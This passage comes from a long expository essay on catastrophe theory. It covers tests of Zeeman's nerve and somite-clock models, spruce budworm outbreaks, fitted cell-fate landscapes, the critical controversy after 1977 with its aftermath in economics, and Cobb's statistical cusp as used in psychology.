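Zeeman also produced a quantitative version of the model with different slow equations, so these numbers do not apply to it. Changing the slow equations can fix the first fault, but the second is harder to fix because a threshold will remain wherever a step in voltage carries the nerve over a fold.

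### Looking for the cusp in a real nerve

Zeeman had conjectured that heart and nerve differ because their slow movements take place on surfaces of different shapes, one with a fold and the other with a cusp. Suckley and Biktashev were amazed to find that nobody had published a direct test of this in thirty years. They tested it on the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and on Denis Noble's 1962 modification of them for heart fibres.

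They first compared how fast the variables change during an impulse. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the voltage and m are fast, and h and n are slow. Two slow variables can act as the two controls of a cusp, so the conjecture could have been right. But they calculated that a cusp would require n⁴ to equal −0.021, which is impossible because a fourth power cannot be negative. With Hodgkin and Huxley's standard numbers, the model has folds but no cusp.

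One of those numbers, the leakage potential of 10.6 millivolts, is open to question because Hodgkin and Huxley chose it instead of measuring it. Raising it to 25 millivolts produces a cusp. But in every reasonable variation Suckley and Biktashev tried, the impulse still hit a fold on the way back and never went around the tip of the cusp.

They also exaggerated the difference in speed a thousandfold, to bring the equations closer to the ideal case that catastrophe theory assumes. The impulse still started suddenly, but its smooth return became a jump. So in the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the smooth return depends on h and n not being much slower than the voltage. Zeeman added the second control to explain the smooth return, but he attributed it to the wrong cause.

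Noble's model has only one slow variable, so it cannot have a cusp. This agrees with Zeeman's choice of a single control for the heart. But here too the simplified equations failed to reproduce how much slower the return is than the start.

### A clock and a moving front

Early in development, a vertebrate embryo forms somites, paired blocks of tissue that later give rise to the vertebrae and the muscles attached to them. Somites appear one after another from head to tail, and their number hardly varies within a species, even between embryos of different sizes. If an experimenter removes cells from a very young frog embryo, it grows into a smaller embryo with the normal number of somites. *Timing Embryo Segmentation* identifies this observation as the starting point of the new model.

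Alan Turing showed in 1952 how reacting and diffusing chemicals can form stripes, but the width of the stripes depends on the chemicals, not the size of the embryo. Suppose an embryo is 4 millimetres long and has 40 segments of 0.1 millimetres each. If it were a fifth shorter, a simple Turing pattern would give it 32 segments, whereas a real embryo would still form 40, each of them smaller.

Cooke and Zeeman (1976), in *A clock and wavefront model*, proposed a mechanism that gets this right. Every cell contains an oscillator, the clock, and neighbouring cells keep in time with each other. A front moves from head to tail, and the cells it has passed change abruptly from unsegmented tissue to somite, but only at one point in the clock's cycle. All the cells that the front has passed since the last tick therefore change together, as a block. The length of a segment is the speed of the front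 multiplied by the period of the clock.

Cooke and Zeeman assumed that each cell's position along the body sets when the cell changes. In a smaller embryo the same range of times covers a shorter distance, so the front of changing cells moves more slowly. If the front takes 30 hours to travel the length of the body and the clock ticks every 45 minutes, the embryo forms 40 segments whether it is 4 millimetres long or 3.2.

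The catastrophe is in the front. Cooke and Zeeman drew it but gave no equations, and François and Mochulska (2024), in *Waves, patterns and bifurcations*, supply them. The splitting factor is p, which increases towards the tail, and time t lowers the normal factor. With the units of time chosen to suit, the equilibria satisfy

x³ − px = −t,

where positive x means unsegmented tissue and negative x means somite. The unsegmented state vanishes when t = 2(p/3)^(3/2), so a cell at p = 3 changes at t = 2 and a cell at p = 12 changes at t = 16. The front reaches every cell in turn without any signal passing from one cell to the next. To get blocks, François and Mochulska add a regular kick from the clock, which pushes all the cells that are close to the fold over it at once.

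The cusp alone does not make the segments equal. If the clock ticks every 2 units of time and each tick marks a boundary at the front's position, the boundaries lie at p = 3, 4.8, 6.2 and 7.6, and each segment is shorter than the one before. Equal segments require p to grow as the 2/3 power of the distance along the body. Thom's theorem permits that change of coordinates, but the equal spacing then comes from the modeller's choice of coordinates.

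### Heat shocks and the discovery of the clock

In 1976, Tom Elsdale and colleagues gave brief heat shocks to embryos of the frog *Xenopus*. The next few somites formed normally, followed by a stretch of disordered ones and then normal ones again. The delay suggests that a change moving down the body had already settled the fate of the cells nearest the last somite before any boundary was visible. The result supports the front, but it is weaker evidence for a clock, since a shock could disturb many other processes.

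Heat-shock experiments on chick embryos in the late 1980s suggested a different explanation. According to *Practical Lessons from Theoretical Models about the Somitogenesis*, a single shock caused defects that recurred every six or seven somites. About that many somites form during one cycle of cell division, so some biologists proposed that cell division sets the pace of somite formation. They found no further link between the two periods.

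Isabel Palmeirim and colleagues found the clock in 1997. *Recent advances in understanding vertebrate segmentation* describes their discovery of a chick gene, *c-hairy1*, whose activity rises and falls every 90 minutes in the tissue that forms somites, which is also how often a chick forms a new pair. François and Mochulska give periods of about 30 minutes for zebrafish, 2 hours for mice and 5 hours for humans. *Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades* notes that an insect, the flour beetle *Tribolium*, has such a clock too.

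The model also predicts that a slower clock should give longer segments, and therefore fewer of them in a body of the same length. Christian Schröter and Andrew Oates confirmed this in 2010 with a mutant zebrafish whose clock runs slow. Snakes seem to show the effect of a faster clock. A snake has 315 somites and a mouse 65, and each snake somite is about five times smaller relative to the tissue it comes from. François and Mochulska use these figures to argue that the snake's clock runs about five times faster than the mouse's, relative to the rate of cell division.

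### Which part came from catastrophe theory?

François and Mochulska give catastrophe theory too much credit when they say it predicted the oscillator 21 years before the proof. The oscillator runs in cycles, which Thom's theorem does not cover. Catastrophe theory did lead Cooke and Zeeman to the right question, which was why the tissue ends up in blocks if cells change abruptly as a smooth front passes. They answered it by adding the oscillator, which came from outside the theory.

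The rule for segment length does not depend on the cusp either. Any front that moves at a steady speed past a steady clock gives segments equal to speed times period, even if the cells respond along a steep curve with no fold. An experiment could distinguish a fold from a steep curve only by reversing the signal at the front, and neither the discovery of *c-hairy1* nor the work on the slow zebrafish clock did that.

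The front itself is still in dispute. *Evolvability in vertebrate segmentation* calls its identity and nature controversial, though most biologists think that a growth signal called FGF controls it. The signal is strongest at the tail, and the front would be the place where it drops below a critical level. Several findings do not fit a front that sweeps smoothly towards the tail and stops each clock as it passes:

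- The cells at the head end of a future somite should stop oscillating first, because the front reaches them first. François and Mochulska report that they stop last.
- Tissue treated with Noggin, a protein that blocks another signal, forms balls of about the size of normal somites, nearly all at once and without the clock. The balls lack properly arranged front and back halves, so the clock may matter more for that arrangement than for size.
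- Ertuğrul Özbudak's group found that the zebrafish clock periodically lowers the activity of Erk, a protein that relays the FGF signal. Pulses of a drug that blocks Erk could restore segments in fish without a working clock. Özbudak discusses the work in the Node's *Periodic inhibition of Erk activity drives sequential somite segmentation*.

This last result led to a rival model, which *A New Chapter in Early-Stage Development*, from Cincinnati Children's, calls the clock-dependent oscillatory gradient model. In this model, the clock makes the signal itself rise and fall, so the front advances in steps. *RNA–Protein Dynamics of the Segmentation Clock and Its Implications in Developmental Disorders*, a recent review, likewise concludes that mechanical forces in the tissue help form a boundary, which is not simply the result of the oscillator stopping.

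Even so, *Spatiotemporal control of pattern formation during somitogenesis* describes Cooke and Zeeman's original model as the most influential in the field. New work such as *Hierarchical chromatin polyvalency governs robust gene regulation and organogenesis* still starts from a clock and a moving front. The clock is the best-supported part of the model. Cooke and Zeeman knew nothing about its chemistry, but they specified that something in these cells had to oscillate once per somite, which was enough for other people to recognise it.

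### Budworms and balsam firs

The spruce budworm is a moth whose larvae eat the needles of balsam firs in eastern Canada. For 40 to 70 years at a time it is extremely rare. Then its numbers rise more than 100,000-fold within three or four years. The larvae strip whole forests, and after a few years of this most of the mature trees die. The budworm population collapses and young firs take over.

Like Zeeman with war, Jones began by proposing a cusp because the description of the outbreaks resembled one. The state is the density of larvae. The controls are the area of branches, which grows as the trees age, and the amount of foliage per unit of branch. He then compared this guess with a detailed computer simulation of the forest that drew on more than 25 years of field data. The simulation already existed and had been built for a purpose unrelated to catastrophe theory.

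Jones found the equilibria by holding branch area and foliage constant and searching for larval densities that stayed the same from one year to the next. He measured both controls on a scale from 0 to 1. With full foliage, the low population became unstable at a branch area of 0.260, and the high one vanished when branch area fell below 0.175. These two folds met in a cusp where foliage dropped to 0.60. A forest without budworms matures to a branch area of 0.65, far beyond the first fold, so an outbreak is inevitable in average weather.

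Sussmann and Zahler's charge of circular reasoning does not apply here, because Jones found the folded surface in equations written for another purpose. The surface is still a property of a simulation, and one part of it was an assumption. Nobody knew what keeps budworms rare between outbreaks, so the simulation kept their density from falling below a fixed minimum, which is the lower stable state.

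Jones also reported where the theory fitted badly. The larvae were supposed to be the fast variable, but a very small population adds few individuals even when it is doubling, so the outbreak started well after the forest had passed the fold. Weather caused more problems. In constantly good weather the fold disappeared, and insect numbers rose and fell every six or seven years. In constantly poor weather a mature forest could go without an outbreak indefinitely, unless something raised the density of larvae above about 10 per ten square feet of foliage. With a realistic mixture of weather, the simulation behaved almost as it did in average weather, but tree rings show that real outbreaks tend to follow runs of good years.

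He suspected that the simulation lacked moths flying in from other forests, which would lift a sparse population into the range where it grows fast. Runs with a constant supply of immigrant moths supported this. Because the simulation's variables were larvae, branches and needles, the mismatch pointed to a missing process that a forester could look for. When a prison riot comes earlier than a cusp model predicts, by contrast, the modeller can always say that tension was higher than the sickness reports suggested.

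The folded surface implied that spraying would end an outbreak only if it cut the number of larvae below the unstable middle state, which takes a larger cut early in the outbreak than late. Weaker spraying merely keeps the trees alive, so there is always food for the next outbreak. Jones thought many parts of eastern Canada were already in this position.

In 1978 Jones, Donald Ludwig and C. S. Holling published a much simpler model, now a standard textbook example. In suitable units, the number of budworms N changes at the rate

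dN/dt = rN(1 − N/k) − N²/(1 + N²).

The first term is growth at rate r up to a limit k that the forest sets. The second is the number of budworms that birds eat. Birds pay little attention to rare budworms, eat more as budworms become common, and stop when they are full. If k is above 5.2, there can be two stable populations. At k = 10, the sparse one vanishes when r rises past 0.56, and N jumps from 1.1 to 7.7. The dense one lasts until r falls below 0.38. A 100,000-fold jump requires a far larger k. Here the cusp follows from how birds feed, which ecologists can study even when there is no outbreak.

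### Landscapes fitted to cells

Thom wanted above all to explain how the cells of an embryo become different tissues. In the 1940s the biologist Conrad Waddington had pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling through branching valleys. For decades the valleys were only a metaphor. *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* (Sáez, Briscoe and Rand, 2022) describes a framework, based partly on catastrophe theory, for turning the valleys into models that can be fitted to data.

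The framework needs more than Thom's list because, as *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics* (2021) stresses, a cell's fate also depends on the routes between hollows, which his local theorem does not cover. Thom's list lacks an event called a heteroclinic flip, which changes these routes. If a ball leaves its hollow over a pass with two valleys on the far side, a small change in the slope beyond the pass can switch the ball's path from one valley to the other, although no hollow has appeared or vanished. According to *A geometrical perspective on development* (2023), folds and flips are enough to turn any landscape of this kind into any other with the same topology.

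Each cell ends up in one valley or the other, but the proportions in a population of cells can change smoothly. Suppose random jolts spread the cells' paths around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and the dividing line between the valleys is at 0. If a signal gradually moves the average from −1 to 1, the share of cells entering the right-hand valley rises smoothly from 16 to 84 per cent. Seeing two separate types of cell therefore does not prove there is a cusp, just as two humps in a histogram did not prove one for Zeeman's dogs.

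Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022), in *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics*, fitted a landscape to pluripotent stem cells, which can still become any tissue of the body. They exposed the cells to different combinations of signalling factors and measured what proportion became each type. They then used approximate Bayesian computation, in which a computer draws trial values for the numbers that shape the landscape, simulates cells rolling through it with random jolts, and keeps the values whose proportions come close to the measured ones. This produces a range of acceptable landscapes instead of one best fit, which shows how uncertain the fit is.

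The fitted landscape predicted how cells would respond to combinations of signals. It also contained two ways of choosing between two fates. In one, the starting hollow has two exits, and the signals determine which opens. In the other, it has a single exit, and the signals switch the path beyond it from one fate to the other. Both produce the same two cell types, so a biologist can tell them apart only by varying the strength and timing of the signals, not by looking at the final types. For this reason, *A geometrical perspective on development* discusses which experiments are most informative and warns that finding the right landscape for a set of data is tricky.

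A harder test is to apply a landscape to cells that were not used to fit it. *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models* does this for the cells that form the lower part of the spinal cord. The researchers fitted a landscape to measurements of gene activity in single mouse cells, then applied it to human organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells, which develop on a different schedule. The model accurately predicted the proportions of cell types in the organoids and identified which decisions depend on Shh, a signal from the rod of tissue beneath the spinal cord. The analysis assumes that every cell settles into a fixed state and excludes cells that oscillate, so it could not describe the segmentation clock.

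## How criticism changed the theory's standing after 1977

In the public argument over catastrophe theory, people usually treated models of prisons, nerves and embryos together, as evidence for or against a whole way of doing science. Supporters could therefore defend a weak model by pointing to a strong one, and critics could dismiss a strong model because of a weak one.

### From exposition to attack

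Before attacking catastrophe theory, Hector Sussmann explained it in a 42-page article, "Catastrophe Theory", published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 1975. A year later, he was writing about its "alleged applications" in politics, sociology and economics. He left out all but one example of Thom's applied work, citing his Popperian view of science. Thom made few claims that an observation could refute, so a Popperian had little to test. Zeeman had named his control variables and, for Gartree prison, given them numerical values. That made his models better science than Thom's by Popper's standard, but also easier to attack.

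Other criticism had already appeared in 1976, when *New Scientist* published the engineer James Croll's "Is Catastrophe Theory Dangerous?" and Rosenhead's attack on the prison model. In April 1977 Gina Kolata, a journalist at *Science*, brought the doubts to a much larger readership with "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes".

Kolata's article brought the criticism to a new audience, and its title added the suggestion that people admired the theory only because everyone else did. The theory was receiving plenty of praise. That same spring, an announcement of a lecture by Zeeman at Northwestern University quoted a description of it as the most important development in mathematics since calculus. Smale reported this in a sentence reproduced in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*. But Kolata's title was unfair to the mathematics, because Thom's theorem had a proof,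 while the prison model had no comparable support. *Science* later printed letters from four readers, and then one from Sussmann under the heading "Catastrophe Theory: A Skeptic".

### The exchange in *Nature*

In October 1977 Zahler and Sussmann published "Claims and Accomplishments of Applied Catastrophe Theory" in *Nature*. Earlier critics had mostly targeted individual models, but this five-page article attacked the whole applied programme. Rosser combines two of the article's complaints into a dilemma in which models without numbers were useless and models with numbers used them improperly, leaving no good application in the social sciences.

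The war model fits the first half of this dilemma and the prison model fits the second. Zeeman's model of territorial fish fits neither, because it makes a testable prediction without fitted numbers. A qualitative model can be useful if it predicts an order or a direction that people did not already know. The critics had found many bad models but had not shown that every model of this kind must be bad.

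The critics also complained that some of the crucial papers had first appeared in unrefereed conference proceedings. Rosser finds this complaint petty in retrospect. Where a paper appeared was also a poor guide to its quality, since the prison and stock market models, which drew some of the heaviest criticism, had both appeared in journals.

In December *Nature* printed six letters under the heading "In Support of Catastrophe Theory", from Zeeman, Stewart, Woodcock, Guckenheimer, Berry and a group led by the embryologist Ruth Bellairs. Thom wrote separately a few weeks later. The letters are good evidence that the theory did not survive only because people were afraid to contradict it, since a physicist and several embryologists defended it under their own names. They are weaker evidence for the social models. Zahler and Sussmann had already accepted that the theory could work in structural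 mechanics, so further successes in physics did not answer their criticism.

The quarrel became rather personal. In 1979 a satire of the critics' work appeared under the names "Fussbudget and Snarler".

### A hundred pages and a nine-page review

Sussmann and Zahler published their longest critique, a hundred-page paper, in *Synthese* in 1978. It covered biology as well as the social sciences, whereas Sussmann had discussed only the social sciences in 1976. This made the critique more informative, because biological models can be tested in a laboratory. Their claim that Zeeman's nerve equations made wrong predictions has held up well.

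In the seven-page version for *Behavioral Science*, Sussmann and Zahler concluded that the theory helped social scientists neither qualitatively nor quantitatively. That is a much bigger claim than that the existing models were weak, and a handful of bad models can't establish it, particularly when the theory was only a few years old and almost nobody had tried to collect data for it.

Smale reviewed Zeeman's selected papers in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in November 1978. He was a harder critic to dismiss. Papadopoulos recounts that Smale had proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about spheres, in high dimensions in 1961, the same year Zeeman proved it in dimension five. Smale had also been in close contact with both Thom and Zeeman in the early 1970s.

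*catastrophe theory ii* (2021), a collection of quotations, includes Smale's judgement that the theory is "more a philosophy than mathematics". He granted that it combines two of the most basic ideas in modern mathematics, dynamical systems and the singularities of maps, but thought it did so in an arbitrary and constrained way.

Smale's objection was different from Sussmann and Zahler's. A dynamical system is anything that changes by a fixed rule, and many such systems never settle to rest. Smale, whose work in the 1960s had helped lay the foundations of chaos theory, thought elementary catastrophe theory left those systems out and covered only the ones that settle, like a ball rolling downhill.

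Smale was right about the constraint, and the theory's supporters behaved as if they agreed. In his 1983 overview, Stewart called the elementary theory mathematically complete and said the main challenge was to extend it. He surveyed some twenty extensions from the previous decade, including work on the onset of oscillation, chaos and systems with symmetry. But a constrained theory can still be the right one for a beam or a caustic. Smale had also encouraged the economist Hal Varian to study catastrophe theory, which led to what Rosser considers perhaps its most influential application in economics.

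### Mathematicians in the middle

Some mathematicians sided with neither camp. John Guckenheimer, for example, saw a real defect in how the theory was used but still thought it worth defending. In 1973 he had pointed out that using time as a control variable causes problems, a more serious technical objection than most of those that followed. In 1977 he wrote one of the letters of support in *Nature*, and in 1978 he published "The Catastrophe Controversy" in the *Mathematical Intelligencer*, which Rosser counts among the balanced accounts.

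Michael Deakin, a mathematician at Monash University, had written to *Science* after Kolata's article. In 1980 he published a long survey of the arguments on both sides, in which he treated catastrophe theory as mathematics allied with a new and controversial methodology. Nobody refuted the mathematics, which is Thom's theorem. Most of the criticism was about the methodology, the practice of seeing a jump, proposing a catastrophe and then looking for the controls. Zeeman's defenders were right to reply that the mathematics was rigorous, but this did not answer most of the criticism.

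Vladimir Arnold's criticism was about credit and tone. He plainly thought the mathematics important, since he had extended Thom's classification much further. But he also listed people who had studied such singularities before Poincaré. By the late nineteenth century, many geometers were working on the singularities of curves and surfaces, and some of their results had already reached textbooks. This earlier work made it harder to justify the press's announcements of a new Newton.

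Arnold also complained of the theory's "mysticism". He had some reason to, since Thom had written in 1975 that catastrophe theory favours "a dialectical, Heraclitean view of the universe", in which archetypes are always at war. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus held that conflict produces everything. An engineer can calculate when a strut will snap without believing this.

### What the Navy's advisers would pay for

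The American navy took an interest in the theory only after the attacks. In February 1979 its personnel research centre in San Diego published a report by W. A. Hillix and colleagues, who thought the theory had not yet fulfilled its promise but that it was far too early to dismiss it. In 1980 Zeeman presented a paper on administration, with models of endangered institutions, job satisfaction and committees. Other speakers at European meetings in 1980 and 1981 applied the theory to cost accounting and budget planning in universities.

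The Office of Naval Research then paid for a wider review, which Johnson and Lacher ran at Florida State University and completed in August 1983. They brought small groups of mathematicians, statisticians and university administrators to Florida, and took a draft to Warwick for comments from Zeeman, Stewart and the statistician J. Q. Smith. Neither Sussmann nor Zahler took part.

Johnson and Lacher gave the critics much of what they wanted, despite the reasons to expect a friendly report. They saw little reason to fund more work on elementary catastrophe theory itself, with two small exceptions, because it was essentially complete. They also advised the navy to postpone research on organisational effectiveness, the subject of the programme that had commissioned them, until someone had found out whether the theory was useful in the social sciences at all.

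To find out, they recommended three to five years of support for projects that would collect data on particular social models. They would fund a proposal only if it did all of the following:

- It contained a model based on catastrophe theory whose variables already had names, though not necessarily scales.
- It argued credibly that the model was plausible, as far as qualitative reasoning allowed.
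- It discussed which variables the researchers could and should measure.
- It indicated what methods they would use to measure them.

Johnson and Lacher also advised reviewers to be wary of applicants who confused their model with reality, stated their hypotheses vaguely, discussed Thom's theorem naively or unsoundly, or promised to solve a major problem with relatively little effort. They said a research team needed competence in mathematics, statistics and the relevant social science, and doubted that one person would often have all three.

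Beyond these short projects, they wanted five to ten years of work on detecting and measuring catastrophes in data. They also wanted indefinite support for research on systems under constant random disturbance, since real institutions are never as still as a ball resting in a bowl.

The four requirements would have excluded the war model, because Isnard and Zeeman did not say how to measure threat or cost. But they are requirements for starting a project, and a model that meets them may still be false. Suppose a navy psychologist proposes that sailors' morale follows a cusp, with workload and trust in officers as the controls. The proposal meets the requirements, because the variables are named, the idea is plausible and questionnaires can measure all three variables. But if the psychologist questions each sailor only once, two humps in the scores will be no better evidence for a cusp than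 they were with the bold and timid dogs.

Johnson and Lacher did not require a comparison with a smooth curve, or a prediction made before the data came in. Hillix and colleagues had suggested a better test in 1979. They wanted psychologists to put more emphasis on changing the causes step by step, which would let them check for hysteresis. Johnson and Lacher's later list of requirements leaves this out, although a good applicant could have included it under methods.

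### Thom concedes and Zeeman does not

Thom and Zeeman had begun to disagree before the critics became famous. The proceedings of a 1974 conference at Warwick include Thom's "Answer to Christopher Zeeman's Reply". When the critics attacked the theory in 1977, Thom worried that it might follow cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, which had also been fashionable and then lost its standing.

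In 1983 René Thom conceded that criticism of the models' "pragmatic inadequacy" was "in essence well founded", but he did not accept that this made the theory worthless. He attributed that judgment to a "neo-positive epistemology", the view that science consists of testable predictions, and said that catastrophe theory was meant to understand reality and classify analogous situations.

Thom had said much the same before, which suggests that he was not simply retreating under criticism. In an essay that Zeeman reprinted in 1977, he wrote that scientists who complained that the theory offered only analogies were stating its proper aim. He thought it was probably the first coherent theory of analogy since Aristotle. As a student at the École Normale Supérieure in the 1940s, he had already wanted to study the philosophy of science, but the director, a physicist, talked him into mathematics. A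 later book of interviews with Thom is titled *Prédire n'est pas expliquer*, "To predict is not to explain".

Thom's defence is sincere, but it protects the models less than he thought. Saying that a prison riot is analogous to a buckling beam implies that disorder in a prison shows hysteresis. If it does not, the analogy is false, however deep the theory that suggested it. An analogy can still lead researchers to a good question, as it did for Cooke and Zeeman, but someone must then answer it by other means.

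The philosopher Boutot went further than Thom and called the theory a real revolution in science. Thom was gloomier, and *Does catastrophe theory represent a major development in mathematics* notes that both sides in that debate quote his statement that "catastrophe theory is dead". After he died in 2002, obituaries reported that the theory's decline had left him somewhat depressed and withdrawn.

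The two founders, Thom and Zeeman, were still disagreeing in 1994. The year before, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had argued that mathematicians should clearly separate speculation from proof, and had used Thom's career as one of their cautionary tales. Thom and Zeeman both replied in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, a collection of letters from Michael Atiyah and other mathematicians. Thom agreed that the description of his career was fairly accurate. He wrote that after the Fields Medal he had given way to his natural tendencies, with "eventually disastrous" results. He still believed that mathematics could be applied qualitatively in biology, but he admitted that hardly anyone read such papers. He called them "babies without parents", because mathematicians saw no need for them and biologists could not follow them.

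Zeeman called Jaffe and Quinn's account of catastrophe theory misleading. He wrote that Thom's work on singularities was firm, and that Thom had dealt with the gaps by stating precise conjectures and urging others to prove them. The French mathematician Bernard Malgrange had acknowledged that one of his main theorems began as a conjecture of Thom's, and that Thom had to work hard to overcome Malgrange's scepticism. Zeeman added that his own book contained a complete proof of the classification for up to five controls, and he had the stronger case on all these points.

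He was less convincing about the applications. He wrote of "hundreds of successful scientific applications" and said that experimenters had confirmed several of his own predictions. He also said that the controversy had been short because the critics were "a few journalists and mathematicians" who did not know the science and did not fully understand the mathematics. In his view, the letters to *Nature* had answered Zahler and Sussmann's scientific mistakes, and his own lecture had dealt with Smale's mathematical mistakes.

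The number may well be right if it includes optics and engineering, but Zeeman did not divide it by field or name the predictions that experimenters had confirmed. Successes with light and beams are not evidence that the theory works for committees. The most impressive confirmation of his work, the discovery of the clock in the chick embryo, came three years after this letter, and the direct test that went against his account of the nerve nine years after it.

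His description of the critics is wrong. Croll was an engineer and Rosenhead an operational researcher. Smale knew the relevant mathematics as well as almost anyone alive, though he may have made mistakes in the review. By 1983 Thom also found the models inadequate in practice.

### Did the rejection go too far?

In the popular account that Szpiro (2006) gives in *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*, Sussmann and Zahler published a "devastating critique" in 1978, and the theory then suddenly disappeared from the scholarly literature. The historian David Aubin, quoted in *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014), also says the theory died in bitter controversies by the end of the 1970s. Chaperon and Laudenbach (2022), in *Opera omnia di Renè Thom*, concede that the enthusiasm was sometimes delirious, but regard the sudden halt as hardly more justified than a change of fashion. They edited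 Thom's collected works, so they are not neutral.

Rosser's survey gives a rough measure of how quickly economists stopped using catastrophe theory. By a rough count, he describes 12 applications from 1974 to 1979 (two a year), ten from 1980 to 1987 (a little over one a year), and about five from 1988 to 2003 (about one every three years). These are only the examples he selected, but he wanted to show that the theory was still useful, so he had no reason to leave out recent work. The later drop is therefore probably real.

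Economists kept using catastrophe theory for most of the decade after 1978, then largely stopped. Rosser reports that hardly any paper in a leading economics journal mentioned it in the ten years before 2003. By then the science writer John Horgan was using it as his prime example of an intellectual fad, alongside cybernetics, chaos and complexity. The economist Paul Krugman had already joked that he had forgotten more of it than most people ever knew.

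Rosser thinks that scholars threw out the baby with the bathwater, a phrase that Oliva and Capdeville had applied to the dispute in *Behavioral Science* in 1980. He agrees that there was hype, that many applications broke the theory's own conditions, and that most of the criticism of the prison model was valid, but he thinks the theory's reputation fell too far. He notes that it fell least among mathematicians, partly because it had never been as high among them. Rosser had used the theory in his own research, so he too had an interest in how it was judged.

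Varian's 1979 model of the business cycle supports Rosser's argument well. In the model, national income adjusts quickly and the capital stock adjusts slowly. Investment follows an S-shaped curve as income rises, an idea Varian took from earlier economists. The economy is in equilibrium where saving equals investment, and a straight saving line can cross an S-shaped curve three times. The outer two crossings are stable, so income can be high or low with the same capital stock. As capital changes, the investment curve shifts until one stable state vanishes and income jumps to the other.

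Varian then let saving depend on wealth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investment rises by at most 30 cents for each extra dollar of income. If households save 20 cents of each extra dollar, the saving line and the investment curve can cross three times, and each crossing is an equilibrium. If households lose much of their wealth and start saving 35 cents, the saving line is steeper than the investment curve everywhere, so the two can cross only once. Income then has no higher equilibrium to jump back to, and the recovery is slow. Wealth is the splitting factor, and it determines whether a downturn ends with a jump, as in a recession, or becomes a long depression.

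The model answers the objection about potentials, because a model with a single fast variable always has one. It also makes a testable prediction that recoveries should be slower after a large loss of wealth. But it relies little on Thom's theorem, because the S-shaped curve came from the economist Nicholas Kaldor in 1940 and anyone can find the crossings with a ruler.

Fischer and Jammernegg tried in 1986 to estimate a cusp from economic data, which few economists had done. They used American figures from June 1957 to June 1983, with inflation as the state variable and unemployment and expected inflation as the control variables. They estimated that the tip of the cusp was at about 7 per cent on each control. Inflation jumped in 1973–74, came down, jumped again at the end of 1977 and then fell gradually after 1980, as the economy passed round the tip. Their work was much closer to what Johnson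 and Lacher had asked for than most models of the 1970s. But two upward jumps are little evidence for locating a cusp, and the extreme rises in oil and food prices in the early 1970s could have pushed inflation up sharply even without one.

Rosser's best practical example comes from fishing. In 1986 Carl Walters used a fold to study trout in the Great Lakes, where heavier fishing lowers the stock gradually until it collapses. He looked for a way to keep the catch high without causing a collapse, and called it a "surfing" strategy. Rosser says this refutes the common belief that catastrophe theory had no practical application. The example does show that folds are useful, but it is less clear that it vindicates the theory, since ecologists can get a fold from predator-prey equations without Thom's list.

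The same doubt applies to most of what economists did later. Models with several equilibria are now common in economics, and Rosser describes them as closely related to catastrophe theory. He also lists newer methods for modelling sudden change, many of which do not need a potential function. If economists can model the same jumps with other methods, they lost little by dropping the name "catastrophe theory".

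Later researchers may have lost something by not reading Thom's 1972 book. In 2003 Florian Wagener studied how to manage a lake that farms pollute with fertiliser. Such a problem can have a Skiba point, a level of pollution that separates lakes best steered towards a clean state from those best left dirty. Wagener found that a certain kind of cusp guarantees that such a point exists. Thom had described that cusp in his book, but Wagener's paper never mentions catastrophe theory by name.

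Rosser is right that economists came to avoid more than the critics had discredited. He recommends using the theory where its conditions hold and applying ordinary statistical standards to the results. He does not suggest that economists go back to proposing a cusp just because something jumped, and the evidence would not support doing so. He points out that methods for testing the theory statistically had existed since the statistician Loren Cobb's work in 1978, although few of the critics seemed to know about them and economists hardly used them. Psychologists, who stayed more open to the theory than most, used them much more.

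## Fitting the cusp to data in psychology

Zeeman's equation gives exact values of x for each a and b, but real observations never fall perfectly on the surface it defines. In the late 1970s Loren Cobb turned the cusp into a statistical model by adding random noise. His model assigns a probability to every possible observation, so a researcher can compare the cusp with rival models on the same data. Psychologists built on Cobb's model to do some of the statistical work that Johnson and Lacher called for in 1983.

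### Adding noise to the cusp

Without noise, the state moves at the speed a + bx − x³. Cobb added a stream of small, independent random pushes:

dx = (a + bx − x³)dt + σ dW.

Here dW is the random push during a short time dt, and σ sets its strength. These pushes move the state itself and can knock it from one hollow into the other, whereas measurement error changes only the value an observer records.

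After a long time, the share of time that the system spends near each value of x settles down to a fixed density, p(x). The flow of states across any point must then balance. The pull of the landscape carries (a + bx − x³)p across the point, and the noise, which spreads states from crowded places to empty ones, carries (σ²/2)·dp/dx back. Setting the two equal and dividing by p gives

d(ln p)/dx = 2(a + bx − x³)/σ².

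With σ² = 2, integrating this gives

p(x) ∝ exp(ax + bx²/2 − x⁴/4).

The expression in brackets is −V, so each hollow in the potential becomes a hump in the density and the ridge becomes a trough. The table shows the density for a = 0, relative to its value at x = 0.

| x | b = −1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.47 | 3.5 |
| 1.73 or −1.73 | 0.02 | 9.5 |
| 2 or −2 | 0.002 | 7.4 |

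At b = −1 there is one hump, at 0. At b = 3 there are two, at 1.73 and −1.73. The noise also puts about 16 per cent of observations at b = 3 in the inaccessible middle, between −1 and 1.

Tilting the landscape strongly favors one state. At a = 1 and b = 3, both hollows still exist, but the density's right-hand hump is about 31 times as high as its left-hand one. This ratio is the same wherever the system started, because over a long enough time the noise carries it across the ridge so often that its history no longer matters. Cobb's density therefore contains no hysteresis, although hysteresis is among the best evidence for a cusp. If jumps are rare during a study, most people who start in the left-hand state will still be there at the end, and the formula will badly underestimate how many people are in that state.

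### From questionnaires to controls

A psychologist with a pile of questionnaires does not know a and b. Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2009), in *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R*, present a widely used software package, called cusp, that estimates them. It treats each control as a weighted sum of measured variables, for example

a = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ and b = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂,

and treats x as a rescaled version of the measured outcome. Any trial set of weights gives each person their own a and b, and so their own density curve. The height of the curve at that person's x measures how probable the model makes their answer. The computer looks for the weights that make all the answers together most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. An answer in the trough between two humps counts against the model, as it should.

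Both measured variables can enter both sums, so the data can show which one acts as the splitting factor, or whether the two are conflicting factors, like a dog's rage and fear. But weighted sums keep the axes straight, even though Thom's theorem also allows curved axes.

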